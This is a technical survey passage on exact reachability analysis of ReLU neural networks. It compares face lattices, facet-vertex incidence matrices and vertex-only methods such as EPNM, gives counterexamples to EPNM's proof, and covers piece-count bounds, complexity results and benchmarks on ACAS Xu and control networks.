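A non-empty face of the d-dimensional cube fixes each coordinate at −1, fixes it at 1 or leaves it free, so the cube has 3ᵈ non-empty faces. In five dimensions, these 243 faces are 32 vertices, 80 edges, 80 two-dimensional faces, 40 three-dimensional faces, 10 facets and the cube itself. The lattice has 810 links between these faces.

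In five dimensions, storing every face takes a modest amount of memory. The largest possible ACAS Xu piece, with 310 facets and 93,942 vertices, has only 565,503 non-empty faces, about six per vertex. The 20-dimensional cube has about a million vertices but 3.5 billion faces. For an image in which all 784 pixels can vary, the input box has about 10³⁷⁴ faces.

A polytope with few vertices can still have a large face lattice. The d-dimensional cross-polytope also has 3ᵈ non-empty faces, although it has only 2d vertices. With ten inputs, an L1 ball has 20 vertices and 59,049 faces, so a program that stores the whole lattice loses the main advantage of vertices for this input set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lattice becomes complicated in high dimensions.

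Exact analysis of image networks is still possible if few pixels vary. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, use face lattices for an exact pixel-level analysis of a network trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. For larger problems, including the image classifier VGG16, they offer a faster version that considers only selected sensitive neurons in each layer. Yang (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Repair of Deep Neural Networks in Autonomous Systems*, describes the result as an under-approximation, meaning it can miss reachable outputs. The faster version can therefore find violations but cannot prove that none exist.

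### The facet–vertex incidence matrix

In 2021, Yang's group introduced a smaller data structure, the facet–vertex incidence matrix, in *Reachability Analysis of Deep ReLU Neural Networks using Facet-Vertex Incidence*. The matrix has one row per facet and one column per vertex, with a 1 where the vertex lies on the facet and a 0 elsewhere. It omits the faces of intermediate dimension but loses no combinatorial information, because every face other than the polytope itself is an intersection of facets, and its vertices correspond to the columns with a 1 in all of those facets' rows.

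For the positive part of the tetrahedron, with each new vertex named after the edge it lies on, the matrix is:

| Facet | A | B | AC | AD | BC | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from ABC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| from ABD | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| from ACD | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| from BCD | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| new rectangle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The program gets the column for a new vertex from the two endpoints of the edge it lies on. For example, A and C both lie on facets ABC and ACD, so the new vertex on edge AC lies on those two facets and on the new one.

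Two vertices share an edge exactly when no third column has a 1 in every row where both of their columns do. The columns for AC and BC share a 1 in the first and last rows. No other column has a 1 in both rows, so AC and BC share an edge. The columns for AC and BD share a 1 only in the last row, where AD and BC also have a 1, so the segment between AC and BD is a diagonal of the rectangle. This is the combinatorial test from the double description method, applied to bit strings the program already has.

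Counting shared facets is faster. If F is the incidence matrix, the matrix product FᵀF gives the number of shared facets for every pair of vertices. In d dimensions, for d up to four, two vertices are joined by an edge exactly when they share at least d − 1 facets. If no edge joins them, the smallest face containing both has at least two dimensions. In four dimensions, such a face lies on at most two facets, fewer than the required three. In five dimensions, a two-dimensional face can lie on four or more facets, so the count can give false edges, as it does for the opposite corners of the square in the earlier example. When all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network vary, a program therefore needs the stricter test for any piece that is not simple.

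Pieces can stop being simple even when the input set is a box. For example, the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 cuts off one corner of the cube [−1,1]³ and passes through the three neighbouring vertices. Each of these vertices then lies on four facets of the larger part instead of three. In practice, this happens only when a plane passes exactly through a vertex or when a tolerance treats small values as zero.

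Yang and colleagues illustrate the matrix with a three-dimensional polytope with six facets and eight vertices, the same numbers as a cube. A one-to-one affine map changes only the coordinates of the vertices, not the matrix. The table compares the two structures for a cube in d dimensions.

| Dimension | Vertices | Non-empty faces in the lattice | Size of the matrix | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
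| 3 | 8 | 27 | 6 × 8 | 48 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 10 × 32 | 320 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 20 × 1,024 | 20,480 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 | 40 × 1,048,576 | 41,943,040 |

The incidence matrix for the 20-dimensional cube takes about 5 megabytes, much less than the 168 megabytes for the vertices' coordinates in double precision. The number of vertices is then the limiting factor, as it is for any method that lists them.

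An incidence matrix takes less memory than a face lattice, but the program has to recompute the edges. With a lattice, it looks up the edges and checks their signs. With a matrix, it has to compare every positive vertex with every negative one. A five-dimensional piece with 10 facets has at most 42 vertices and therefore at most 441 such pairs, which is manageable. The largest possible ACAS Xu piece could have 2.2 billion pairs, compared with 234,855 edges in its lattice. The matrix therefore suits pieces with few vertices, and it can also work in dimensions where the lattice has too many intermediate faces. Zago and colleagues drop the facets as well.

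Yang and colleagues report that their program became about five times as fast and used about half as much memory when they combined the exact analysis with an over-approximation. If the over-approximation, an enlarged version of a piece's outputs, contains nothing unsafe, the program can discard the piece without dividing it further. The gains come from discarding these pieces, so they don't measure the advantage of the matrix over the face lattice. The program still finds every unsafe output, but it no longer computes the complete reachable set.

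Veritex, a tool that Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues present in *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, includes both data structures and also uses them to repair unsafe networks. It computes all the unsafe pieces and retrains the network to move the outputs at their vertices towards the nearest safe outputs, repeating this until a new analysis finds no violation. Yang and colleagues repaired all 35 unsafe ACAS Xu networks this way, with an average accuracy of 99.74% relative to the original networks. Thirty-three of the repairs took less than four minutes each, and the other two, on networks with large input boxes, took about one hour and two hours.

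## Working from vertices alone: the EPNM algorithm and a gap in its proof

Face lattices and incidence matrices both store more than the vertices. In January 2023, Zago and colleagues published Exact Polytope Network Mapping (EPNM), a method that keeps only the vertices and recomputes the edges in every layer. It uses no inequalities to describe polytopes, so it never converts between representations. However, the published algorithm is not exact, because it can leave out part of the reachable set, even for a single layer with three neurons.

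### The steps in one layer

For each vertex list that enters a layer, the program

1. maps every vertex v to Wv + b;
2. applies the midpoint test to every pair of vertices and records the pairs that share an edge;
3. adds a point wherever an edge crosses a coordinate hyperplane zᵢ = 0;
4. uses an LP to check whether the origin lies in the polytope, and adds it if so;
5. sorts the points by orthant;
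6. sets all negative coordinates to zero;
7. removes the points that are not vertices of their list's convex hull.

The coordinate hyperplanes divide n-dimensional space into 2ⁿ regions called orthants. In the plane, these are the four quadrants. Each orthant corresponds to one activation pattern.

In the running example, step 1 gives the diamond. Step 2 tests the six pairs of vertices and finds the diamond's four sides. Two of these sides cross z₂ = 0, so step 3 adds (1,0) and (−1,0). The origin lies inside the diamond, so step 4 adds it. For the pattern (1,1), step 5 then collects (0,1), (1,0) and (0,0), which are the vertices of the correct triangle. The other three lists are also correct.

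A point with a zero coordinate belongs to more than one orthant, and step 5 copies it into each of them. When the program adds a crossing point, it has to set this coordinate to exactly zero. If rounding leaves it slightly positive or negative, the point goes into only one list, and the neighbouring piece loses a vertex. The pseudocode also allocates an array entry for each of the 2ⁿ orthants. For a layer of 50 neurons, that would take 9 petabytes at 8 bytes per entry, so a practical program has to store only the non-empty lists.

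For the input box of an ACAS Xu network, step 2 needs up to 992 LPs, two for each of the 496 pairs of vertices. A star-set program needs at most 100 LPs to determine which of the first layer's 50 hyperplanes cross the same box. Zago and colleagues run steps 2 and 3 in parallel, with one task per vertex. The tasks are uneven because each vertex is tested only against those after it in the list, so the first of the 32 vertices has 31 partners and the last has none. This imbalance may be one reason the measured speedup fell short of the ideal.

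### The gap in the induction

Zago and colleagues first prove, correctly, that cutting a polytope P with one halfspace creates new vertices only where edges of P cross the boundary of the halfspace. They then extend this result "by induction" to an orthant, which is the intersection of n halfspaces. They conclude that every vertex of the piece of P in each orthant is either a vertex of P or a point where an edge of P crosses a coordinate hyperplane.

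The induction fails at the second halfspace because that step requires the edges of the polytope left by the first cut, but EPNM uses the edges of P throughout.

The origin check hides this error in two dimensions. Zago and colleagues notice that a polygon's pieces lose a corner if the origin is left out, and prove that the origin is a vertex of every piece if P contains it. This result is also correct, but it contradicts the conclusion of their induction, because the origin can lie in the interior of P rather than on an edge.

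In general, a piece can have a vertex wherever k coordinate hyperplanes meet inside a k-dimensional face of P. The original vertices are the case k = 0 and the edge crossings are the case k = 1. EPNM finds both, as well as the origin, where all n hyperplanes meet, but it misses any points with 1 < k < n. With two neurons, there are no such points. With 50 neurons and five inputs, EPNM misses the points for k from 2 to 5, and the origin check almost never finds a vertex, because all 50 hyperplanes would have to meet at a single input.

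### A counterexample with three neurons

The smallest natural test is the cube [−1,1]³ with identity weights and no biases. The layer then computes y = max(0, x), and the piece in the positive orthant should be the cube [0,1]³. Anyone can check the algorithm's result by hand:

- The cube has eight vertices, and only (1,1,1) lies in the positive orthant.
- Each of its 12 edges crosses one coordinate hyperplane at its midpoint. Three of these midpoints lie in the positive orthant: (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0).
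- The origin lies inside the cube, so the program adds it.

EPNM therefore stores the convex hull of five points and misses the vertices (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Each missing vertex is the center of a face of the original cube, where two coordinate hyperplanes meet.

The hull consists of two tetrahedra that share the triangle with corners (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0). The tetrahedron whose fourth vertex is the origin has volume 1/3, and the one whose fourth vertex is (1,1,1) has volume 1/6, so the hull fills half of [0,1]³.

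Every point of the hull satisfies y₃ ≤ y₁ + y₂, since all five listed points do. The input (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) maps to itself and violates this inequality, so its output lies outside the hull. The output also lies outside the pieces from the other seven orthants, because every point in those pieces has at least one zero coordinate.

Suppose outputs with y₁ ≥ 0.1, y₂ ≥ 0.1 and y₃ ≥ y₁ + y₂ + 0.5 are unsafe. None of the computed pieces contains such an output, so a verifier based on EPNM would return "holds". But the input (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) violates the property, and so does about one in 1,800 random inputs from the cube.

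Random sampling would reveal the error quickly, because one input in 16 has an output outside the computed set. The EPNM preprint describes no such check.

The loss grows with the dimension. For the cube [−1,1]ᵈ, the list for the positive orthant has d + 2 points, and their hull has volume 1/(d − 1)! instead of 1. In five dimensions, EPNM finds 7 of the 32 vertices and covers one twenty-fourth of the volume.

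The error can occur with only two inputs if the layer has a third neuron. Adding z₃ = x₁ − 2x₂ + 4 to the running example moves the image of the square away from the origin, because z₃ is at least 1. The origin check then fails, and EPNM does not add the point (0, 0, 5.5), where the image meets both of the first two hyperplanes. For the pattern with all three neurons active, EPNM therefore stores only the segment from (0, 1, 7) to (1, 0, 5) instead of a triangle. The input (0.9, −0.5) produces (0.4, 0.4, 5.9), which is missing from the computed set.

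EPNM can also miss a piece entirely. It creates a list for an orthant only if the orthant contains a vertex of P, a point on an edge of P, or the origin. A five-dimensional box has 80 edges, and 50 hyperplanes can divide each edge into at most 51 segments. So, unless the origin lies in the image, EPNM can find at most 4,080 pieces after the first layer of an ACAS Xu network. The actual number can be as high as 2,369,936.

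The preprint has only one version, dated 27 January 2023, and no corrected or journal version seems to exist. Zago and colleagues name a Julia program as their implementation, but it does not seem to be public. The counterexamples apply to the published algorithm, and the program may differ from it, as the code for ExactReach probably differed from its paper.

### Repairing the algorithm

The repair is to cut along one neuron's hyperplane at a time and update the edges after each cut. On the cube, the cut x₁ = 0 creates a square face with four new edges. The cut x₂ = 0 crosses the new edge from (0,1,1) to (0,−1,1) at (0,0,1), which is one of the three missing vertices. The cut x₃ = 0 then gives the other two and the origin, so the separate origin check is no longer needed.

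A layer that splits one polytope into k pieces makes k − 1 cuts, and the program needs a current list of edges before each cut. For the cube, this means seven rounds of 28 midpoint tests, or 196 tests instead of 28. Zago and colleagues recorded 42 pieces after the first hidden layer of one ACAS Xu network. If every polytope cut in that layer had 32 vertices, repeating the full test before each of the 41 cuts would take 20,336 midpoint tests instead of 496.

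Most of these tests are unnecessary because all the new edges lie on the cut. For example, a hyperplane that halves a five-dimensional box creates 16 new vertices. The program only has to test the 120 pairs of new vertices, and the LPs can omit the other vertices. The result applies to both halves.

The program needs no LPs if it records which faces contain each vertex, as a face lattice does, but then it no longer works from vertices alone. This bookkeeping can be fast; Berzins reports that his edge-based method processes millions of cells in seconds on a consumer graphics card.

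A complete repair also has to remove redundant points after each affine map instead of before it, because the map can create new redundant points before the midpoint test runs. Suppose a layer has the neurons z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 1. It maps the corners of the square [−1,1]² to (1.5,3), (−0.5,1), (−0.5,1) and (−2.5,−1). All four points lie on one line, and the midpoint test finds no edges among them. EPNM then stores only the point (1.5,3) for the positive quadrant, although the piece there is the segment from (0,1.5) to (1.5,3).

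Removing redundant points after the affine map solves this problem, which is unlikely to affect the ACAS Xu networks. Their first layer maps 5 inputs to 50 neurons and the weight matrices between hidden layers are square, so points merge only if a matrix lacks full rank.

### Results on ACAS Xu property 1

Zago and colleagues tested EPNM on property 1 for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 24 hours per network on a machine with 40 processors. They compared it with several earlier methods:

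| Method | Holds | Violated | Unknown | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNM | 43 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ExactReach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| MaxSens | 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Ai2 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Duality | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| NSVerify | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Reluplex, rerun | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Reluplex, published results | 41 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

MaxSens and Ai2 enclose the reachable set in a larger one, and their 90 reported violations are false alarms. ExactReach timed out because it tests every activation pattern of a layer.

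The comparison with Reluplex is less informative. For the earlier methods, the rerun used implementations from the Julia library published with the survey by Liu and colleagues, not the original developers' code. When Yang and colleagues ran Reluplex on a desktop processor, it proved property 1 for 28 networks within five hours each. The 45 timeouts in the rerun therefore probably reflect the Julia implementation more than the method.

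The time limit was also long by later standards. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports a limit of 116 seconds for checking one property on one ACAS Xu network.

EPNM's 43 verdicts are correct. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, face lattices, ReluVal and Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode each proved property 1 for all 45 networks. These three methods work in very different ways, so a shared error is unlikely.

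However, if the program follows the published algorithm, the EPNM runs do not prove the "holds" verdicts. In exact arithmetic, every point that EPNM adds to a list lies in the true piece, so the computed set is always part of the reachable set but may not be all of it. A reported violation is therefore real, but "holds" only means that the computed part contains no unsafe output.

For the same reason, property 1 cannot reveal the gap. The property is true for every network, so EPNM can only return "holds" or time out, however much of the output set it misses. A program that computed only one output per network would have returned 45 correct verdicts.

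Property 2 would have been a better test, because Yang and colleagues found that 39 of the 45 networks violate it. The unsafe region can be small. For network (1,2), the inputs that violate property 2 form 104 polytopes, while the network has 45,606 pieces over the whole input box. A method that misses pieces could easily miss some or all of those 104 polytopes.

### Why merging pieces can increase the work

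Zago and colleagues also propose two methods that merge pieces to keep their number low. Approximate Polytope Network Mapping (APNM) replaces each layer's output with a single convex hull. Partially Approximated Polytope Network Mapping (PAPNM) merges the pieces in groups of a chosen size.

They expected APNM to be faster than EPNM, but it was slower. For one ACAS Xu network, they recorded the number of vertices in three layers, starting with the 32 vertices of the input box. At the third recorded layer, the counts were:

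| Method | Vertex lists | Vertices in total | Average per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPNM, no merging | 149 | 2,502 | 16.8 |
| PAPNM, groups of two | 117 | 21,977 | 187.8 |
| PAPNM, groups of four | 78 | 85,404 | 1,094.9 |
| APNM, one hull | 1 | 313,286 | 313,286 |

The preprint appears to swap the two PAPNM columns. At the second recorded layer, EPNM had 42 lists, which make 21 groups of two or 11 groups of four. The table above switches the columns back.

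The running time depends mainly on the number of vertices per list, because the midpoint test checks every pair of vertices in a list. A list of 313,286 vertices has about 49 billion pairs, and each LP has one weight per vertex. If EPNM's 149 lists are similar in length, they have about 20,000 pairs in total, and each LP has about 17 weights.

Merging creates so many vertices because the pieces extend in different directions. Each activation pattern sets different coordinates to zero, so the pieces lie in different coordinate subspaces of the 50-dimensional space, and their convex hull can have a much higher dimension than any of them. For example, 50 segments that start at the origin and run along different axes have 50 edges. Their hull is a 50-dimensional simplex with 1,275 edges, because every pair of its 51 vertices shares an edge. Each edge can cross up to 50 hyperplanes in the next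 layer, and each crossing adds a point.

APNM's counts fit this explanation. Its hull had 323 vertices at the second recorded layer, so at least 312,963 of the points at the third must be edge crossings. Producing that many crossings with 50 neurons requires at least 6,260 edges, but a simple five-dimensional polytope with about 323 vertices has about 800 edges.

In low dimensions, merging can reduce the work. In the running example, the hull of the four output pieces is the triangle with vertices (0,0), (2,0) and (0,1).

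EPNM's count is too low for an exact method, because the gap in the algorithm makes it lose vertices and whole pieces. The missing vertices alone do not account for the difference, since there would still be only about two million pairs if each of the 149 lists had ten times as many vertices.

APNM has the same gap, so its result does not always contain the reachable set. One counterexample is the square [−1,1]² with a layer where z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ and z₃ = 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2. The input (0,0) produces (0,0,1), but all points APNM computes satisfy y₃ ≤ y₁ + y₂ + 0.5, so their hull excludes this output. PAPNM merges lists that can already lack vertices, so its result can also miss part of the reachable set. Updating the edges after each cut would repair both methods, but it would not reduce the number of vertices that merging creates.

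## What sets the total cost: pieces, dimension and work per piece

As APNM's slowdown shows, having fewer pieces does not help if each one takes much more work. The running time of every exact method depends on both quantities:

total cost ≈ number of pieces × work per piece.

The network and the input set determine the number of pieces, and the representation changes only the work per piece. In microbenchmarks by Yang and colleagues, face lattices and star sets produced the same number of pieces on each of the four networks that both programs finished, although their running times differed. The number changes only if a program divides the input set in advance, merges pieces or deletes redundant ones.

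Published times fit the formula well. Antal and colleagues report 542 to 13,143 pieces for property 4 on 13 ACAS Xu networks. On 11 of the 13, computing the reachable set took 9 to 19 milliseconds per piece.

Most of the operations are crossing tests. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) reports 39,835 pieces for an ACAS Xu network. Producing them takes 39,834 cuts but up to 12 million crossing tests. A fast test therefore matters more than a fast cut, unless a cut takes hundreds of times as long as a test.

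### Pieces from one layer

Let R(n,d) be the largest number of regions into which n hyperplanes can divide d-dimensional space. The last hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the other n − 1 hyperplanes divide it into at most R(n−1,d−1) parts. Each part splits one existing region in two, so

R(n,d) = R(n−1,d) + R(n−1,d−1).

Starting from R(0,d) = R(n,0) = 1, this gives the arrangement bound already used for cutting one neuron at a time:

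R(n,d) = C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d).

For the two neurons and two inputs of the running example, the bound is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the four pieces of the square. For 50 neurons and five inputs, it is

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936.

The same layer has 2⁵⁰ conceivable patterns, about 475 million times as many. If a layer has no more neurons than inputs, however, the sum equals 2ⁿ and so excludes no patterns. For example, a layer of 50 neurons that takes a 784-pixel image as input could produce all 2⁵⁰ patterns.

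Training does not lower the number of regions for a single layer over the whole input space. Gaines and Bi trained networks with one layer of 16 neurons and four inputs, and each had exactly 2,517 regions, as the formula predicts. For five inputs the formula gives 6,885, but the networks averaged 6,884.87, so at least one search missed a region, probably because of rounding.

A bounded input set usually contains only some of a network's linear regions. Two of the microbenchmark networks have two inputs and one layer of 500 neurons, so each can have up to 125,251 regions. Yang and colleagues counted only 16,760 and 4,339 pieces in them, and those totals count some pieces more than once.

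### Pieces from several layers

Each piece that enters a layer can split into at most R(n,d) pieces, so L layers of n neurons produce at most R(n,d)^L pieces. For the six hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network, this bound is about 1.8 × 10³⁸.

Trained networks have far fewer regions than the bound allows. The table compares the bound with Gaines and Bi's average counts for networks with five inputs and 16 neurons per layer, trained on small classification problems. It also gives the number of regions the same neurons would produce in a single layer.

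| Hidden layers | Compounded bound | Same neurons in one layer | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 47 million | 242,825 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 330 billion | 1,925,357 | 1.78 million |
| 4 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8,303,633 | 5.03 million |

In these networks, the number of pieces depends mainly on the total number of neurons and little on how they are arranged in layers. Pieces shrink as their number grows, and a new hyperplane misses most of them. For example, when a 64th hyperplane joins 63 others in five dimensions, it crosses at most 637,393 of 7,666,240 regions, or about 8%. The bent hyperplane of a neuron in a later layer seems to behave similarly. The compounded bound instead assumes that a layer's hyperplanes divide every incoming piece as finely as they could divide the whole space.

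Specially chosen weights can make the number of pieces grow exponentially with depth. The function 2·max(0,x) − 4·max(0,x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0,1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. A network that applies this function 20 times in succession has one input and 40 neurons, and it divides the interval into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pieces, whereas a single layer of 40 neurons could produce at most 41.

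### The effect of the input set

If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were in one layer, they could divide the whole five-dimensional space into about 20 billion regions. Yarbrough and colleagues found far fewer pieces, 39,835, because the input set is a limited box. If each neuron split the same share of the existing pieces, a share of 3.6% would produce that count.

Changing the input set can affect running time more than changing the network. Antal and colleagues tested two robustness properties on each of eight networks that keep a drone hovering. For the largest network, which has 12 inputs and 448 hidden neurons, exact analysis took 0.8 seconds for one property and exceeded the 48-hour limit for the other.

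Extra neurons may add no pieces. Two of Yang and colleagues' microbenchmarks, which have three inputs and come from unrolling a control loop, have 1,427 and 2,292 neurons, but both have 25,312 pieces. Another pair has 3,057 and 3,822 neurons, and the larger network has about half as many pieces (236,062 instead of 462,833). A neuron that keeps the same sign throughout the input set must be tested on every piece but never cuts one.

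The number of pieces is hard to predict. Vincent and Schwager know of no method that estimates it accurately without enumerating the pieces. Yarbrough and colleagues note that counting the regions exactly is #P-complete even for one hidden layer, and so at least as hard as any NP problem. The hard cases must have hyperplanes in special position, since the formula for R(n,d) gives the count for all others.

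### How the work per piece grows with the number of inputs

A piece has at most 2d facets on average, the same number as a box. If it also has as many vertices as a box, a crossing test on the vertices takes d·2ᵈ multiplications. The same test on the inequalities takes up to two LPs. As a rough rule, an LP of this size needs 2d pivots of 2d² operations each.

| Inputs | Vertices | Vertex test | Two LPs, roughly |
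|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 160 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 8,000 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 491,520 | 27,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 | 64,000 |

By this estimate, vertices lose their advantage at around ten inputs. The exact point depends on the software. The time it takes to start an LP solver favours vertices, while the time it takes to update the edges after each cut favours inequalities.

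Vertices with stored adjacency work best for networks with few inputs and many neurons, such as the microbenchmark with three inputs and 3,057 neurons. Checking every neuron for a piece with eight vertices takes about 73,000 multiplications, whereas a star set may need 6,114 LPs. The face-lattice program enumerated all 462,833 pieces in about five and a half hours, while NNV, which used star sets, did not finish within ten hours.

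Hyperlyve, the program by Yarbrough and colleagues, also computes vertices. Like Vincent and Schwager's RPM, it moves from piece to piece, but it finds each piece's facets and vertices with Quickhull instead of testing the inequalities one by one with LPs. For the ACAS Xu network it took 8 seconds, compared with 350 for RPM and 1,212 for Relucent, another enumeration tool.

Much of this gain probably comes from parallel processing. Hyperlyve took about 4.6 seconds even on networks with a few hundred pieces, which suggests a fixed start-up time. Subtracting that time leaves 0.09 milliseconds per ACAS Xu piece. The test machine had 64 cores, so each piece may have used up to 5.5 milliseconds of processor time. RPM took 8.8 milliseconds per piece, so if it ran on one core, the change of method may account for only a 1.6-fold speedup. Yarbrough and colleagues expect LPs combined with a bounding-box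 test to become faster than Quickhull as the number of inputs grows.

For networks with many inputs, inequalities are the only practical choice. Antal and colleagues analysed a classifier of sonar signals with 60 inputs and 60 hidden neurons. A box over its inputs has 120 inequalities and about 10¹⁸ vertices. With star sets, the exact analysis of four test signals took between 4 and 206 seconds when the permitted change to the inputs was 0.01, and less than 4 seconds when it was 0.001. The smaller change took less time because fewer hyperplanes cross the smaller box, even though it has the same number of vertices.

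### L1 balls after a cut

A single cut can greatly lengthen a polytope's vertex list. An L1 ball around a 784-pixel image has only 1,568 vertices. Suppose a neuron's hyperplane passes through the centre of the ball and contains none of its vertices. Opposite vertices then lie on different sides, so each side has 784. Every pair of vertices except opposite ones shares an edge, so 784 × 783 = 613,872 edges cross the hyperplane. Each crossing point becomes a new vertex of both halves, so each half has 784 + 613,872 = 614,656 vertices.

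With 784 inputs, the next cut creates even more vertices. If k hyperplanes in general position pass through the centre of the ball, their common intersection with the ball is a slice with 2·C(d,k+1) vertices, where d is the number of inputs. For two hyperplanes and 784 inputs, that is about 160 million vertices, and each of the four pieces around the slice includes all of them. With five inputs, a slice by two hyperplanes has only 20 vertices.

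Hyperplanes far from the centre add fewer vertices. One that separates a single vertex from the rest crosses 1,566 edges, which leaves the larger part with roughly twice as many vertices as the original ball. The vertex form therefore suits a high-dimensional L1 ball only if few neurons cut it and those cuts are near its corners.

The ball's usual H-representation has 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, too many to list, but a program can avoid listing them by adding variables. For a ball of radius 1, it writes the change to the image as p − q, where p and q have nonnegative entries that together sum to at most 1. This takes 1,568 variables and 1,569 inequalities. A star set can use this system directly, with one basis vector for each variable, and its LPs stay manageable after any number of cuts.

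### The complexity of reachability

Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce an output in a given polytope is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because an activation pattern can serve as a certificate, and a single LP checks whether some input with that pattern produces an output in the polytope.

A short reduction from 3-SAT shows that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. The network has one input in [0,1] for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and two kinds of outputs:

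- For each variable, it computes max(0,xᵢ) − max(0,2xᵢ − 1), which is zero only if xᵢ is 0 or 1.
- For each clause, it adds up the values of the three terms, subtracts the sum from 1 and applies a ReLU. For the clause above, this gives max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃). When the inputs are 0 or 1, the result is zero exactly if the clause is true.

The network can therefore output all zeros exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

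This reduction needs one input for every variable, so it does not cover networks with a fixed number of inputs. For these networks, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time if the number of layers is also fixed. The algorithm goes through the network layer by layer and stores each piece as a list of inequalities with an affine map. With d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons, its running time is at most n^(Ld) times a polynomial in the size of the problem. For ACAS Xu, n^(Ld) is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, so the bound is little help in estimating actual running times.

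The exponent in the running time probably has to depend on the number of inputs, d. Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in d, even for one hidden layer. An algorithm whose running time is a function of d times a fixed polynomial would therefore imply FPT = W[1], which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

Froese and colleagues also argued that enumerating the pieces is essentially optimal, but their argument relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the hypothesis that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. That hypothesis is false, so the optimality claim has lost its basis. Fortnow and Gasarch covered OpenAI's refutation in *Computational Complexity* in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, with a formal proof in Lean. The NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness proofs still stand, although the refutation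 removes one reason to believe that FPT and W[1] differ.

The refutation does not help verifiers in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one input if the network can be arbitrarily deep. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks with four neurons per layer and convex input sets in [0,1]⁴. The proof builds a small network that simulates a Turing machine when applied repeatedly, then joins copies of it into one deep network.

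### Uses and sizes in 2025 and 2026

Exact enumeration is most useful for control systems, which often have only a few state variables. Vincent and Schwager, for example, search for starting states from which a system settles at its target. Their largest case, TaxiNet, steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. Its closed loop has about 100,000 pieces, roughly a hundred times as many as in earlier work on such systems.

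To prove stability, Yarbrough and colleagues train a ReLU network as a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and decreasing along every path of the system. The network is affine on each piece, so they only need its values at the vertices to check that it is positive. To check that it decreases, they bound the system's dynamics separately on each piece. They used this method on systems with up to ten state variables.

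These networks are difficult for other tools because many hyperplanes meet at the target. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, RPM returned incorrect results on two of them. This arrangement of hyperplanes also reduces the number of pieces. In three dimensions, 24 planes through a common point create at most 554 regions, compared with 2,325 for planes in general position.

The table lists some of the largest exact computations.

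| Method | Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperlyve | Rejoin, a learned controller | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 940 s |
| Hyperlyve | TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 78 s |
| Gaines and Bi | Trained classifiers | 5 | 64 | 5.03 million on average | Not reported |
| Star sets (Antal and colleagues) | Drone controller | 12 | 384 | Not reported | 109 s |
| Star sets (Antal and colleagues) | Sonar classifier | 60 | 60 | Not reported | Up to 206 s |

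RPM and Relucent both exceeded the one-hour limit on the Rejoin and TaxiNet networks. Hyperlyve's result is exact only up to a tolerance, because the program discards any piece whose largest inscribed ball is smaller than a set threshold.

The Rejoin result required a bounded input set. Gaines and Bi tried to enumerate a network with eight inputs and only 128 neurons over the whole input space, and stopped after 8 million pieces. With eight inputs, a single layer of 128 neurons could create about 1.5 trillion regions.

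Unlike Hyperlyve, Berzins's program uses a graphics processor, but it outputs vertices without the inequalities that Yarbrough and colleagues need for their stability tests.

Hybrid zonotopes avoid listing the pieces. A zonotope is the image of a box under an affine map. A hybrid zonotope adds variables that can only be −1 or 1 and linear equations linking all the variables, so a single object can represent a union of polytopes. The exact reachable set of an ACAS Xu network needs at most 300 of these two-valued variables, one for each neuron that can change sign. This makes the set quick to build, but checking a safety property requires solving a mixed-integer program, which in the worst case means searching exponentially many sign combinations.
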